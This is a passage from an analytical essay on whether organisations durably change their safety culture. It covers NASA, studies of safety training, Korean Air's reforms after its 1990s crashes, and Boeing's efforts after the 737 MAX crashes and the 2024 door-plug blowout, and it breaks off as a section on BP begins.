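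The physical repair outlasted the change in how NASA handled warnings. The redesigned boosters did not cause another accident, but NASA came to read each safe return as proof that the known defect in the foam was harmless, as it had with the seals. Carroll and Fahlbruch (2011) cite Columbia as a recurring event with causes reminiscent of Challenger, and conclude that accident analysis has only partly delivered the learning it promised. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler built their theory of learning and forgetting from the same two accidents before testing it on drug companies. Because NASA is a government agency, its case suggests that a fixed budget and a deadline can weaken a reform without any pressure for profit.

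After the Columbia accident, NASA created a safety culture programme with regular assessments, awards for safe behaviour, training and published guides. Beckel and colleagues find it hopeful that the programme is in its sixteenth year. That at least suggests commitment, but a programme can last that long without making managers more willing to listen to a worried engineer.

### What safety training improves

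Companies can improve safety before an accident happens, and researchers have tested many programmes meant to help. *The effects of industry risk level on safety training outcomes* (Hutchinson, Luria and colleagues, 2022) combined 90 reports on safety training, covering 100 groups of workers. It expressed the effects in standard deviations so that studies with different measures could be compared. An effect of 0.87 would put the average trained worker ahead of about 81% of untrained workers, and an effect of 0.25 ahead of about 60%.

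| Outcome | All industries | Low-risk industries | High-risk industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety knowledge | 0.87 | No clear difference by risk | No clear difference by risk |
| Motivation to work safely | 0.78 | 0.39* | 1.12 |
| Compliance with safety rules | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| Safety climate | 0.32 | 0.01* | 0.36 |
| Safety participation | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.13* |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.*

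Training improved workers' knowledge much more than their participation, which means effort beyond the rules, such as taking the initiative to make the workplace safer. Of the five outcomes, participation is the closest to reporting bad news. In high-risk industries, training greatly increased workers' motivation but had little or no effect on their participation. A manager who looked only at an attitude survey would think the training had worked very well.

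The effects behind these averages varied widely between studies. For 59 of the groups, researchers compared workers before and after the training without a control group, so other changes during that time could have contributed to the results. Hutchinson and colleagues did not find significantly different effects in the studies with control groups, which is somewhat reassuring.

### Better scores and fewer accidents

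Hutchinson and colleagues found only three studies that measured accidents or injuries. Factory training in China reduced injuries significantly, and young workers who had received safety education before starting work had fewer injuries over the next two years. A programme for carpenters produced a reduction too small to distinguish from chance. Three studies are too few for a general estimate, and all three concerned everyday injuries, which are a poor guide to process safety.

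*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies that measured injuries or a close substitute. The most effective measures were engineering controls, which remove a hazard or separate people from it, especially when they worked without anyone having to decide to use them. Programmes aimed at a group or a whole organisation worked better than those aimed at individuals. Efforts to improve safety climate, for example by training leaders to talk more about safety, had modest effects over short follow-up periods. Training alone had little effect. Laws and enforcement had fairly small effects, but they can reach many workplaces at once.

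This ranking supports changing equipment and rules rather than attitudes. It is less helpful to a company that can't remove its hazard through engineering, or whose managers decide whether to install safeguards.

The research behind these findings is weak. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025) examined 53 reviews published since 2015, and most of those that graded their studies rated them poor or only moderate. Common faults included small samples, participants dropping out and reliance on workers' own reports. Several reviewers warned that such faults can inflate the apparent effects. Few studies counted injuries or deaths, and none of the 16 evaluations in one review of dairy industry safety programmes did. Many measured knowledge or safety climate instead, without showing that improving either reduces accidents. The 53 reviews include the one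 by Dyreborg and colleagues, so the two sources are not independent.

Transport is closer to the problem of rare disasters. Nævestad, Hesjevoll and Phillips (2018), in *How can we improve safety culture in transport organizations?*, found 20 studies of attempts to improve safety culture in road, rail, sea and air transport. Nearly all reported improvement, but researchers may not publish failures. Nævestad and colleagues identified only two studies with high-quality designs, which had a control group and measurements before and after. One was an eight-month trial at an Australian regional airline, where staff reported more hazards and managers acted on more of them. The trial applies the reporting test on a small scale, but eight months is too short to apply the persistence test.

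### How long the gains last

In studies that did follow up later, some gains lasted and others faded. Beckel and colleagues describe an eight-week experiment in which supervisors received weekly feedback on how often they talked with workers about safety. The share of their conversations about safety rose from 9% to 58%, and workers' use of earplugs rose from 25% to 73%. Both gains were still there five months later. In a study of nursing homes, supervisors learned to support employees' family lives, partly in the hope that less stressed employees would follow safety rules more closely. Compliance was higher after six months, but the gain had disappeared after twelve.

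The two programmes were too different for a fair comparison, but the effects of frequent feedback about a specific behaviour may last longer than those of general support. A follow-up of five or twelve months is too short to show whether a culture has changed. The banks' crises were nine years apart and NASA's accidents were seventeen years apart, and few trials run long enough to detect forgetting over such periods.

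### Why similar programmes succeed and fail

The longest and most impressive result comes from Union Pacific, an American railway whose managers had traditionally punished workers for accidents. Over three years, a programme called Clear Signal for Action trained workers to observe each other with a checklist and give feedback without threat of discipline. Workers and managers then studied the results together and fixed the causes, while managers learned to promote safety without punishment. Beckel and colleagues report that risky behaviour fell by 80%, derailments and other incidents fell by 81%, and workers trusted their managers more.

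Amtrak, the national passenger railway, ran a similar programme called Safe-2-Safer, and unsafe behaviour increased. Nævestad and colleagues describe several reasons. The programme's design kept supervisors and managers off the steering committee, so employees didn't know who was in charge. Some unions stayed out, and the programme competed with several other safety initiatives. Amtrak also stopped using injury rates as a performance goal so that employees would report injuries freely, but this made reducing injuries seem less important, and no other measurable goal replaced the old one.

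Amtrak had earlier hosted one of the pilots of Clear Signal for Action at a single site, and evaluators considered the pilots a success. A good result at one willing site may therefore be weak evidence of what will happen when a company extends a programme to everyone.

Other safety programmes have also depended on managers. Beckel and colleagues describe two industrial plants that introduced the same system for reporting minor incidents and near misses. It worked only at the plant whose leaders were strongly committed to it. On Swedish building sites, the safety climate worsened after the introduction of planning meetings meant to improve safety, perhaps because workers thought managers' real aim was efficiency. Two of the three sites had recently laid people off or changed managers, so the meetings may not have been the cause. But workers who have just seen colleagues laid off have some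 reason to doubt a new safety initiative.

All of these programmes dealt mainly with how workers and their supervisors behave day to day. Beckel and colleagues looked for ways to strengthen each of the ten traits in the International Atomic Energy Agency's model and found none for careful decision-making or a questioning attitude, though they searched only published research and may have missed some. NASA's managers most needed those two traits when engineers asked for pictures of Columbia's wing.

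## Korean Air after its crashes of the 1990s

Korean Air is probably the most cited success in aviation safety. In the 1990s it was one of the most dangerous large airlines in the world, but it has had no fatal crash since December 1999. The family that owned it stayed in control throughout. Popular accounts credit the improvement to an American executive who made Korean pilots speak English. The evidence more strongly supports crediting new training, rules and managers, though so much changed at once that nobody can say how much each contributed.

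### The accident record up to 1999

In *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) compared how often airlines lost aircraft from 1989 to 1998, leaving out deliberate attacks. Its figures include these:

| Airline | Aircraft lost | Departures | Losses per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Airlines (Taiwan) | 5 | 426,000 | 11.74 |
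| Korean Air | 6 | 1,252,000 | 4.79 |
| Asiana (South Korea) | 1 | 576,000 | 1.74 |
| Singapore Airlines | 1 | 598,000 | 1.67 |
| United (US) | 2 | 7,273,000 | 0.27 |
| Japan Airlines and All Nippon | 0 | 3,465,000 | 0 |

Korean Air lost aircraft about 18 times as often as United and repeated some of its own mistakes. In July 1989 one of its planes crashed in fog at Tripoli while the airport's landing system was out of service. Libyan investigators blamed poor crew coordination, probably made worse by fatigue. Korean Air upgraded its training afterwards, but eight years later a similar combination of problems led to the crash at Guam.

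### The Guam crash

On 6 August 1997, flight 801, a Boeing 747 from Seoul, flew into a hill about three miles short of Guam's airport at night, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The glideslope, a radio signal that guides pilots down to the runway at the right angle, was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps, checking their altitude against their distance from a radio beacon. In their training such beacons had always been at the airport, but Guam's was on the hill. They had to count the distance down to zero, fly past the beacon and count up again.

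The captain expected to see the runway and briefed the first officer and flight engineer only sketchily on the stepped descent. He then became preoccupied with whether the glideslope was working and descended below two minimum altitudes, and neither of them objected. The first officer called to abandon the landing about six seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that if the captain had begun to climb at an automatic warning six seconds before that call, the plane would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet.

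The NTSB blamed the captain's briefing and flying, and the other two men's failure to monitor him. It listed the captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate training as contributing causes, along with the US Federal Aviation Administration's decision to restrict a system that warns controllers when a plane is too low. In the simulator, Korean Air's pilots flew a fixed set of approaches that instructors could not vary. The final check used approaches they had already practised, so a pilot could pass without ever flying an unfamiliar one.

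The investigators could not determine why the first officer and flight engineer did not speak up sooner. They may have been unwilling to confront the captain. But the poor briefing may have left them unable to follow what he was doing, or they may have shared his mistake about where the plane was. The first officer was probably also using an out-of-date chart.

Korean Air resisted criticism at first. At the NTSB's public hearing, the airline's deputy director of flight operations admitted that management had been short-sighted and superficial. In March 1998 the airline asked the NTSB to strike his admission from the record, saying he had been following a Korean custom of expressing condolences, but the NTSB refused.

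### Pressure from the government, partners and the US

In October 1998, after seven more accidents and incidents, none of them fatal, South Korea's transport ministry suspended 138 of Korean Air's weekly domestic flights for six months. The airline then announced that it would spend more than $100 million on safety over two years.

In April 1999 a Korean Air cargo plane crashed in a residential area of Shanghai, killing the three people on board and at least four on the ground. Delta, Air France and Air Canada suspended their code-sharing agreements, under which airlines sell seats on each other's flights. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell describes what followed in *The Ethnic Theory of Plane Crashes*, a chapter of his 2008 book *Outliers*. The US Army barred its personnel from flying with Korean Air, and President Kim Dae-jung said the country's credibility was at stake and switched his travel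 to Asiana. Someone also leaked an outside audit that described crews reading newspapers in flight and a captain hitting his first officer for a mistake, though Korean Air called the audit sensationalised.

The founder, Cho Choong-hoon, resigned as chairman that month. His son Cho Yang-ho stepped down as president but succeeded him as chairman, so the family kept control. The change in leadership did not end the crashes immediately. In December 1999, another cargo plane crashed just after taking off from Stansted, near London, killing its crew of four.

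The US downgraded South Korea's safety rating in August 2001 and restored it that December. The downgrade came too late to have started the reforms, although Gladwell lists it alongside the sanctions of 1999. The rating applied to South Korea's aviation regulator rather than to Korean Air. The regulator had been weak. At the time of the Guam crash, it had two inspectors for Korean Air's flight operations, and neither was qualified on any aircraft the airline flew.

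### What the airline changed

Several reforms began before the American executive arrived. In January 1999 Korean Air raised the minimum for promotion to captain from three years and 3,000 flying hours to five years, 4,000 hours and 350 landings with the company, and stopped counting air force time towards the minimum. The airline also adopted what it called more objective criteria for choosing candidates, though length of service clearly still mattered.

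That spring, Korean Air restricted flying in poor conditions at five domestic airports. It banned night operations at three of them when the runway was wet or crosswinds were strong. It also agreed to hand its simulator training to an outside company linked to Boeing. With Delta's help, it developed a new course in crew resource management, which teaches crews to share information and teaches junior members to challenge the captain.

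In January 2000 David Greenberg, a former vice-president at Delta, took charge of flight operations and safety at Korean Air, where no foreigner had ever held such a high position. Greenberg told Nicholas Ionides of the magazine *Airline Business* that there had been plenty of analysis but "very little implementation" before he came. He hired a head of safety from US Airways and appointed a South Korean chief pilot for each aircraft type, with an expatriate deputy for each type that flew abroad. He also set up a unit to check the pilots who tested other pilots.

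Greenberg made fluent English a condition of flying for Korean Air and offered lessons to pilots who needed them. He told Gladwell that "language was the filter" and that he could not recall anyone being fired for poor flying.

### Whether deference to authority caused the crashes

Gladwell argues that respect for rank is so strong in Korean culture that the first officer and engineer could only hint at the danger. The Korean language has six levels of address, which remind speakers of their relative standing. He says speaking English let pilots set that hierarchy aside.

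The blogger who writes as The Korean (2013) pointed out that the Guam crew already spoke mostly English, and put the share at 90%. Gladwell also left out the first officer's remark that conditions at Guam were "no good". Gladwell's list of seven earlier crashes included two planes that Soviet jets shot down and one that North Korean agents bombed. These are serious omissions, but the attacks don't account for the airline's poor record, since the NTSB's loss rates exclude them. In *My Thoughts on Gladwell's Response* (2013), the blogger accepted that the record was poor and disputed only the cause.

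In his reply, Gladwell (2013) noted that Korean Air itself had thought culture was part of the problem. He also argued that pilots keep their cultural assumptions when they speak English, because language reflects culture rather than driving it. That is a reasonable answer to the point about the transcript, but it weakens his claim that speaking English freed pilots from those assumptions.

The best evidence for Gladwell's side came from a reader of the blog, a former officer in South Korea's naval special forces. The blogger had argued that the engineer had no reason to defer to the captain, who was much younger. The reader replied that military seniority put the captain above the first officer, and that an engineer would have hesitated to interfere in a pilot's work. The blogger published a correction. The reader also said that when his unit ordered everyone to use the lowest form of address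 in close-combat exercises, junior members became much more likely to speak up. If he is right, the Korean language can discourage people from speaking up, but a rule about how colleagues address each other can fix that without a switch to English.

Comparisons between airlines make a simple version of the theory hard to believe, but they aren't conclusive. At Korean Air's rate, Japan's two big airlines would have lost about 17 aircraft in the decade, but they lost none. Yet Japan scores only slightly lower than South Korea on power distance, the psychologist Geert Hofstede's measure of how far people accept inequality of rank. Asiana shared Korean Air's national culture and had a much lower loss rate. This is weak evidence, because an airline with Korean Air's underlying risk would have had about a one in four chance of losing no more than one aircraft in as few flights as Asiana flew.

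Enomoto and Geisler (2017), in *Culture and Plane Crashes*, tested the theory on 68 countries, using accidents from 1970 to 2012. After they controlled for the number of flights, income per person and winter weather, each additional point of power distance was associated with about half an additional accident over the whole period. Earlier critics had argued that poor countries have more crashes because they can't afford good airports, maintenance and training. Enomoto and Geisler used income as a proxy for all of these, but in their own data it was barely correlated with spending on airports, so their result leaves that objection largely unanswered.

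First officers outside Korea also hesitate to challenge captains. When the NTSB studied major accidents at American airlines that involved crew errors, it found that the captain had been flying in more than 80% of them and that first officers had often failed to challenge the captain's mistakes. Deference may well have made things worse at Korean Air. But South Korea's national culture did not change much between 1999 and 2000, so something else must explain the change in the airline's accident record.

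### Which change did the work

The improvement is too large to be luck. Korean Air lost no aircraft from 2000 to 2008. If it had kept losing six a decade, the chance of that would have been only about one in 200. At that rate, it would have lost 15 or 16 from 2000 to the end of 2025. It lost one, an Airbus that ran off the runway at Cebu in the Philippines in 2022, on its third attempt to land in bad weather, with no deaths.

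Some of this would have happened anyway, because flying became much safer worldwide. Newer warning systems, for example, compare a plane's position with a terrain map and can alert the crew to a hill well before they reach it. If such improvements alone had cut Korean Air's loss rate by three quarters, it would still have expected to lose about four aircraft by 2025, with roughly a one in ten chance of losing at most one. Asiana had the same regulator and access to the same technology, and it lost three aircraft between 2011 and 2015 despite being smaller. These numbers are small, but they suggest that Korean Air's own reforms made a difference.

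Of those reforms, the emphasis on English is the least likely to explain the improvement in safety, since crews already used English for most of their work. Stricter language tests may still have helped pilots understand controllers, or pushed out some pilots who were weak in other ways.

Teaching crews to challenge the captain was not enough by itself. Korean Air had run a course on this since 1986, and 1,614 crew members had completed it by May 1999, at an airline that employed about 1,600 at the time of the Guam crash. The airline did not grade the sessions, and it had trouble getting some first officers and engineers to intervene. A first officer who has learned to object will still hesitate if the captain might hit him. Hutchinson and colleagues likewise found that safety training improves what workers know far more than what they volunteer to do.

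The new simulator training is more likely to have improved safety, because it corrected a fault that the NTSB had identified as a cause of the Guam crash. The limits on flying in bad weather addressed another known danger, since planes had run off wet runways in 1998. Greenberg probably contributed by making sure that such plans were carried out, and the new checks on examiners made it harder for a weak pilot to pass.

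New people may also have helped. Greenberg planned to hire about 130 foreign captains in 2000, a substantial addition to some 1,700 crew. But foreigners already made up 69 of the 128 captains on the older 747s when flight 801 crashed, so hiring foreign captains had not been enough before.

### How far the change went

Korean Air did well on decisions that required sacrifice. It paid for outside training, restricted its own flights and gave a foreigner authority over its pilots. It also had strong commercial reasons to do so, because its partners had only suspended their agreements and could restore them.

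Korean Air's conduct after the pressure eased is therefore better evidence of whether its culture changed. Greenberg left and the sanctions ended, but the good safety record continued for more than two decades. Some outside pressure remained, though, because regulators and partner airlines continued to inspect the airline.

The evidence on reporting is the thinnest. Korean Air promised pilots a confidential system for reporting errors without fear of reprisal, but a low accident rate doesn't show how often they used it or what managers did with the reports. Deference to the owners clearly survived outside the cockpit. In December 2014 Heather Cho, a vice-president and the chairman's daughter, objected to how a flight attendant had served her macadamia nuts. She ordered the crew chief off the plane, which had already left the gate in New York, and the captain taxied back. The crew chief later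 said company officials had pressed him to lie to investigators.

Korean Air's flight operations can reasonably count as redirected toward safety, even though the rest of the company remained hierarchical. Cho Yang-ho was chairman until 2019, and his son Walter Cho succeeded him. The family's long tenure suggests that a company can make lasting safety improvements under the same owners who presided over its bad record, at least when they hand control of safety to someone else and crashes are visible to outsiders.

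## Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes and the door-plug blowout

Korean Air stopped having fatal crashes soon after it changed how it trained and checked its pilots. Boeing has found reform harder. It reorganised itself around safety after two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, yet in January 2024 a panel blew off one of its new aircraft because workers had left out four bolts. It began a second attempt under a new chief executive that August. By late 2026 the FAA was satisfied with the quality of Boeing's aircraft, but there was much less evidence that workers felt safe reporting problems or that managers acted on those reports.

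### The crashes and the first round of reforms

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa. Both times, flight-control software responded to false readings from a single sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct such a fault, and it had not described the software in the pilots' manual.

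Boeing's own staff had done much of the work of approving the MAX. US law lets the FAA delegate tasks such as approving designs and witnessing tests to a manufacturer's employees, who must do this work independently of their employer. Boeing has more than 1,000 of these delegates and still decides their pay and promotion.

The FAA's *Expert Panel Review Report* of February 2024, written by a panel that Congress ordered after the crashes, lists Boeing's reforms. In 2019 the board created a permanent safety committee, put all the company's engineers under the chief engineer and launched Speak Up, a confidential channel for reporting concerns. Over the next three years Boeing gave itself the power to reclaim bonuses from executives whose negligence compromised safety. It also appointed a chief aerospace safety officer, separated the management of the FAA's delegates from the design teams and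 gave the delegates an ombudsperson.

One of Boeing's main reforms after the crashes was to expand its safety management system, a formal procedure for finding hazards, judging how serious they are and checking that the remedies work. In 2009 Boeing had told the FAA that it expected only small benefits from such a system. In 2015, three years before the first crash, it promised to introduce one as part of a settlement covering 13 enforcement investigations, according to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). The system did not start operating until June 2021, and Boeing did not expect to integrate it fully into production until 2025.

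In a 2021 FAA survey, 35% of the Boeing engineers who worked on the agency's behalf reported conflicts or a lack of independence, an early sign that the reforms were not working well.

### What the expert panel found

The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and the results of seven surveys by the company and its unions, and conducted over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the company on safety culture. Many employees did not know about the safety programmes, and people in all kinds of jobs doubted that the programmes would last.

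Employees distrusted the promise of anonymity in Speak Up, Boeing's reporting system, and preferred to tell their managers, but the panel could not confirm that anyone systematically recorded or resolved what managers heard. Employees who filed reports often never learned the outcome. Managers might investigate complaints about their own departments from employees whose pay they set. The panel thought that Boeing's reorganisation had made it harder to retaliate against the delegates, but that managers could still do so through salaries and furlough rankings. Some delegates said their assignments had changed after they raised concerns.

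Boeing would not have learned much of this from its own metrics. The company tracked how many employees had completed safety training but not whether they understood it. Product safety accounted for only about 4% of executives' annual bonuses for 2022. When the panel asked for data on whether the measures to protect delegates worked, Boeing had none.

One reason for caution is that confidentiality agreements prevented the panel from publishing Boeing's documents, so outsiders can't check its reading of them. Some interviewees also said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, though this would more likely make people guarded than critical. The panel also praised a programme in which trained employees taught safety principles to their colleagues. But its central finding has broad support, since it draws on union surveys and interviews with people from the assembly line to the boardroom.

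### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a few weeks before the panel reported, a door plug flew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed through about 14,800 feet. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where some airlines have an emergency exit. The rapid loss of pressure left eight people with minor injuries.

The NTSB traced the accident to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. On 18 September 2023 workers opened the plug so that others could repair rivets beside it, which meant removing four bolts. Boeing's rules required a record of the removal, which would have triggered an inspection after the plug was closed, but nobody made one. Workers closed the plug the next day without its bolts. NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) notes that none of the specialised door workers was on duty at the time. Over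 three months of flights, the plug crept upward until it came loose.

Boeing had known for years that its removal process was not working. The instructions ran to more than 50 pages and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. Boeing had revised them 11 times since 2013, usually making them more complicated. The process came up in 16 compliance cases with the FAA between 2018 and 2023. Employees also filed 35 Speak Up reports about it between January 2019 and April 2024, though some of these may have come after the accident. Ten were still open at the end of that period.

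Employees who used Speak Up reported bad news, and Boeing responded. In June 2023 it began a formal risk review of removals, but the review was unfinished when the aircraft left the factory. By early 2023, experienced workers had also been saying that new colleagues needed more training. Boeing had lost many long-serving employees during the pandemic and replaced them quickly, often with people who had never worked in manufacturing. The head of the 737 programme estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from about half to between 25% and 30% in a decade. The senior vice president of quality knew of no assessment of the risks this created.

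Much of the first reform had concerned design, where the MAX had gone wrong. The door-plug blowout was a production failure, and the new safety system had barely reached the factory. The NTSB asked 15 managers, inspectors and other workers from the 737 line what a safety management system was, and none could say. Most were comfortable taking concerns to their managers, but a few feared reprisals or doubted that a report would achieve anything.

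The NTSB said it could not assess Boeing's safety culture. It had planned to survey employees in October 2024, but a seven-week strike prevented this, and it decided that a later survey would not reflect conditions when the aircraft was built. It therefore attributed the accident to inadequate training, guidance and oversight. This was sensible, since one accident and a few dozen interviews can prove only so much about a company's culture. Still, Boeing revised the same instructions 11 times without fixing them, which shows that it had trouble acting on bad news, whatever its employees believed about safety.

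### Whether the 1997 merger changed the culture

Many journalists and former employees trace Boeing's troubles to 1997, when it merged with its rival McDonnell Douglas. In their account, engineers had run the old Boeing and would spend whatever it took to get an aircraft right, until executives from McDonnell Douglas rose to the top and made costs and the share price the priority. One of those executives, Harry Stonecipher, later became chief executive and said in 2004 that he had intended to change the culture so that Boeing was run like a business rather than a great engineering firm. In 2001, Boeing had moved its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago, far from the engineers who designed its airliners.

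The expert panel's history of Boeing's human factors specialists, who study how people use equipment, fits this account. They were the best in the industry when Boeing developed the 757 and 767, around 1980, and they worked closely with pilots and engineers in the Seattle area. The panel found that their influence later eroded through reorganisation, decentralisation, downsizing and the headquarters move. This loss is directly relevant to the MAX, whose designers misjudged how pilots would react to a fault. But the panel attributed the loss to a series of administrative decisions and did not mention the merger as a cause.

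The merger explains less than its critics suggest. Boeing launched the MAX 14 years later, under pressure from a more efficient Airbus that it would have faced without the merger. Boeing also had serious failures before the merger, including a 737 rudder that could move the wrong way, which investigators eventually blamed for crashes in 1991 and 1994. The loss of experienced workers after 2020 is a more recent explanation for the door-plug blowout. Dennis Muilenburg, chief executive during the MAX crashes, was an engineer who had spent his whole career at Boeing. Either having an engineer in charge does less for safety than people suppose, or the new culture had by then become entrenched enough to shape Boeing's own engineers.

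If the account is right, an entrenched culture can be replaced. This seems to conflict with the finding that the effects of a new chief executive soon fade, but the merger brought in a group of senior people, and their successors continued in the same direction. The new priorities also took hold more easily than safety does, because cutting costs improved the next quarter's accounts, whereas the crashes came two decades later. Reversing the change would require rebuilding expertise as well as changing attitudes. Boeing told the panel that it had started to rebuild its human factors group.

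### Ortberg's attempt

Kelly Ortberg, an engineer who had led the aerospace supplier Rockwell Collins, became chief executive in August 2024. Machinists went on strike the next month, and in October he announced 17,000 job cuts. He also began what Boeing calls a culture transformation. According to Boeing's *Culture change continues to gain momentum* (2026), the company drew up new values using surveys, focus groups and a team of 40 employees. It tied pay and promotion partly to whether employees act on those values.

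Involving employees may make the values more credible, but Boeing had linked conduct to pay before. It was already assessing executives' individual performance against an earlier campaign, Seek, Speak & Listen, when the panel found that the company gave attention to speaking but little or none to seeking or listening. The link will matter only if employees see managers lose a bonus or promotion for ignoring a warning, or see a colleague rewarded for raising one.

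Boeing has mainly publicised evidence from employee surveys. In early 2025, 67% of employees surveyed said they were proud to work there, down from 91% in 2013. Boeing's *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026) reports that nine months later the figure had risen to 79% and answers to every other repeated question had also improved.

The 2013 figure shows why pride is a poor measure of safety reporting. Nine in ten employees were proud of Boeing that year, though it was already making some of the mistakes that would later harm it. It was designing the MAX, regulators grounded its 787 because of battery fires, and the long series of failed revisions to the removal instructions began.

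Pride can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. The first survey came a few months after a bitter strike and during large job cuts, so some recovery was likely. Employees who are proud of their company may be more willing to protect it by reporting a defect, but they may also see a colleague who reports one as disloyal. More useful figures would include how many reports Boeing resolved, how quickly, and what happened to the careers of the people who made them, but Boeing's announcement had none of these. Boeing did report that employees wanted leaders to spend more time on the factory floor and act on what they heard, which was close to what the panel had found two years earlier.

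### The FAA's restrictions

The second attempt has had something the first mostly lacked, a regulator directly limiting how many aircraft Boeing could build. After the blowout the FAA capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month. This was a conditional restriction, a limit that a regulator lifts only when it has verified improvement, and bank regulators have used similar ones. The FAA had also taken back Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a new aircraft is safe to fly. It has since relaxed both restrictions in stages:

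| Date | FAA action |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Takes over certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft |
| 2022 | Takes over certificates for new 787 aircraft |
| January 2024 | Caps 737 MAX output at 38 a month |
| September 2025 | Lets Boeing issue some certificates, in alternate weeks |
| October 2025 | Raises the cap to 42 a month |
| May 2026 | Allows 47 a month |
| July 2026 | Lets Boeing issue all 737 MAX and 787 certificates |

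The cap gave Boeing a strong reason to improve, because airlines pay most of an aircraft's price on delivery, but the FAA's fines gave it almost no reason to. The agency sought $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024 (Fortune, 2025), less than half an hour of Boeing's 2024 revenue. Yet one of the FAA's allegations was serious. It said that a Boeing employee had pressed an FAA delegate to approve a 737 MAX that the delegate had judged did not comply with the standards, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule.

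Boeing and the FAA agreed on six measures for deciding when production was healthy enough to speed up, including employees' proficiency, hours of rework per aircraft and the number of unfinished jobs when an aircraft leaves the factory. Before the increase to 47 aircraft a month, Ortberg said all of Boeing's performance measures had stayed "green", according to AirInsight (2026). Boeing had also tested its production system at that rate before the FAA's final review, AviationPros reported. The six measures are the kind of precursor counts that Hopkins recommends, but they depend on workers recording what they do. Nobody recorded the opening of the door plug, so its missing bolts could not have appeared in any count before the plug blew off.

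Before Boeing regained certificate authority, it and the FAA (2025) issued certificates in alternate weeks, starting in September 2025. Walsh (2026) reports in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* that their findings were similar after eight months, and the FAA (2026) concluded that production quality was consistent. This is good evidence that Boeing's delegates were not approving aircraft that FAA inspectors would have rejected. However, the delegates knew that the agency was comparing their work with its own, so the result can't show how they will behave under less scrutiny.

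The FAA's judgement also depends on its oversight, which has been weak. AIN's *DOT IG* (2024) reported that in October 2024 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found the FAA's efforts to resolve Boeing's production problems "not effective". The FAA did not use data to decide what to audit. The Anchorage Daily News (2024) reported that the FAA carried out more audits from 2021 to 2023 than its policy required, but had never assessed whether Boeing's safety management system worked. The NTSB found similar faults, including an FAA policy of destroying enforcement records five years after a case closed, although the problems with removals went back at least ten years. The FAA has promised changes, but it set deadlines for some of them as late as March 2028, well after it restored Boeing's authority.

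### Slower production and job cuts

In April 2025 Ortberg told senators that Boeing would not increase production unless its performance measures showed a stable system. That commitment was tested in late 2026. Boeing was struggling to build 47 aircraft a month consistently, and in October it postponed the next increase until 2027, even though it expected to miss its 2026 delivery target for the 737 (Hürriyet Daily News, *Boeing to cut 5 pct of commercial airplane workforce*, 2026). Ortberg said the line would not be fully stable until 2027.

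Delaying the increase is the best evidence so far that Boeing is willing to give up revenue for quality, but it isn't conclusive. An unstable factory wastes money on rework, so slowing down may also have been good business, and Boeing would have needed the FAA's permission for the next increase anyway. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that the FAA was also still auditing a new 737 line in Everett, Washington, which Boeing needs to build faster.

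The delay left Boeing with more workers than it needed. On 9 November it announced that it would cut about 5% of its commercial aircraft workforce, or roughly 2,500 jobs, through departures and layoffs. Stephanie Pope, who runs the division, said factories and suppliers needed more time "to achieve stability", according to KIRO 7's *Boeing to cut 5% of commercial airplane workforce as production ramp slows* (2026). Boeing still planned to increase output, but more gradually.

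The cuts could undo some of the improvement. Boeing lost experienced workers in the pandemic and then hired novices in a hurry, which contributed to the blowout. If veterans leave again and production speeds up in 2027, it could repeat the mistake. Layoffs also make employees warier of annoying their managers, and the panel had warned that Boeing could use furlough rankings to retaliate. The day after the announcement, Boeing's safety chief, Don Ruhmann, told a conference that difficult information usually surfaces first on the factory floor, and stressed that employees keep reporting only if they feel heard and protected (Reuters, *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information*, 2026). He was right, and employees will be able to tell whether he meant it by how Boeing chooses whom to lay off.

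### How Boeing does on the three tests

Boeing failed the reporting test in its first attempt, mostly because it did not act in time on what employees told it. It is unclear whether Boeing would pass now, because its own survey doesn't cover this and the FAA bases its decisions mainly on the quality of the aircraft. In 2025 the NTSB asked the FAA to convene an independent panel to review safety culture across Boeing. Such a panel could ask the same questions as the 2024 panel and see whether the answers had changed.

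Boeing has improved on costly decisions, though usually under pressure. In late 2023 it asked the FAA to exempt a new model, the 737-7, from safety rules so that it could enter service before Boeing fixed an engine anti-ice system that could overheat. Boeing withdrew the request a few weeks after the blowout, when senators objected. The FAA certified the 737-7 in August 2026 after requiring design changes (FAA, 2026), and approved the larger 737-10 that October, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026). Boeing accepted long delays to both models, but the FAA gave it little choice. The slower production increase of 2026 is stronger evidence of improvement, because Boeing had already told investors it was ready to build faster.

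Nobody can yet apply the persistence test, because Ortberg is still in charge, the FAA still limits production, and its inspectors still monitor both the factories and the safety culture. The second attempt at reform is also little more than two years old. The first began four years before the blowout, and for most of those four years Boeing could point to new committees, new reporting channels and a safety system that the FAA had accepted.

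## BP from Texas City to Deepwater Horizon

Like Boeing, the oil company BP promised to reform after a disaster and then had another. An explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. BP responded with a new chief executive, a new management system and larger refinery budgets. In 2010 its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon rig and causing the largest marine oil spill in US history. BP then reformed again, more thoroughly, and has not had an accident on that scale since.

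### The explosion at Texas City

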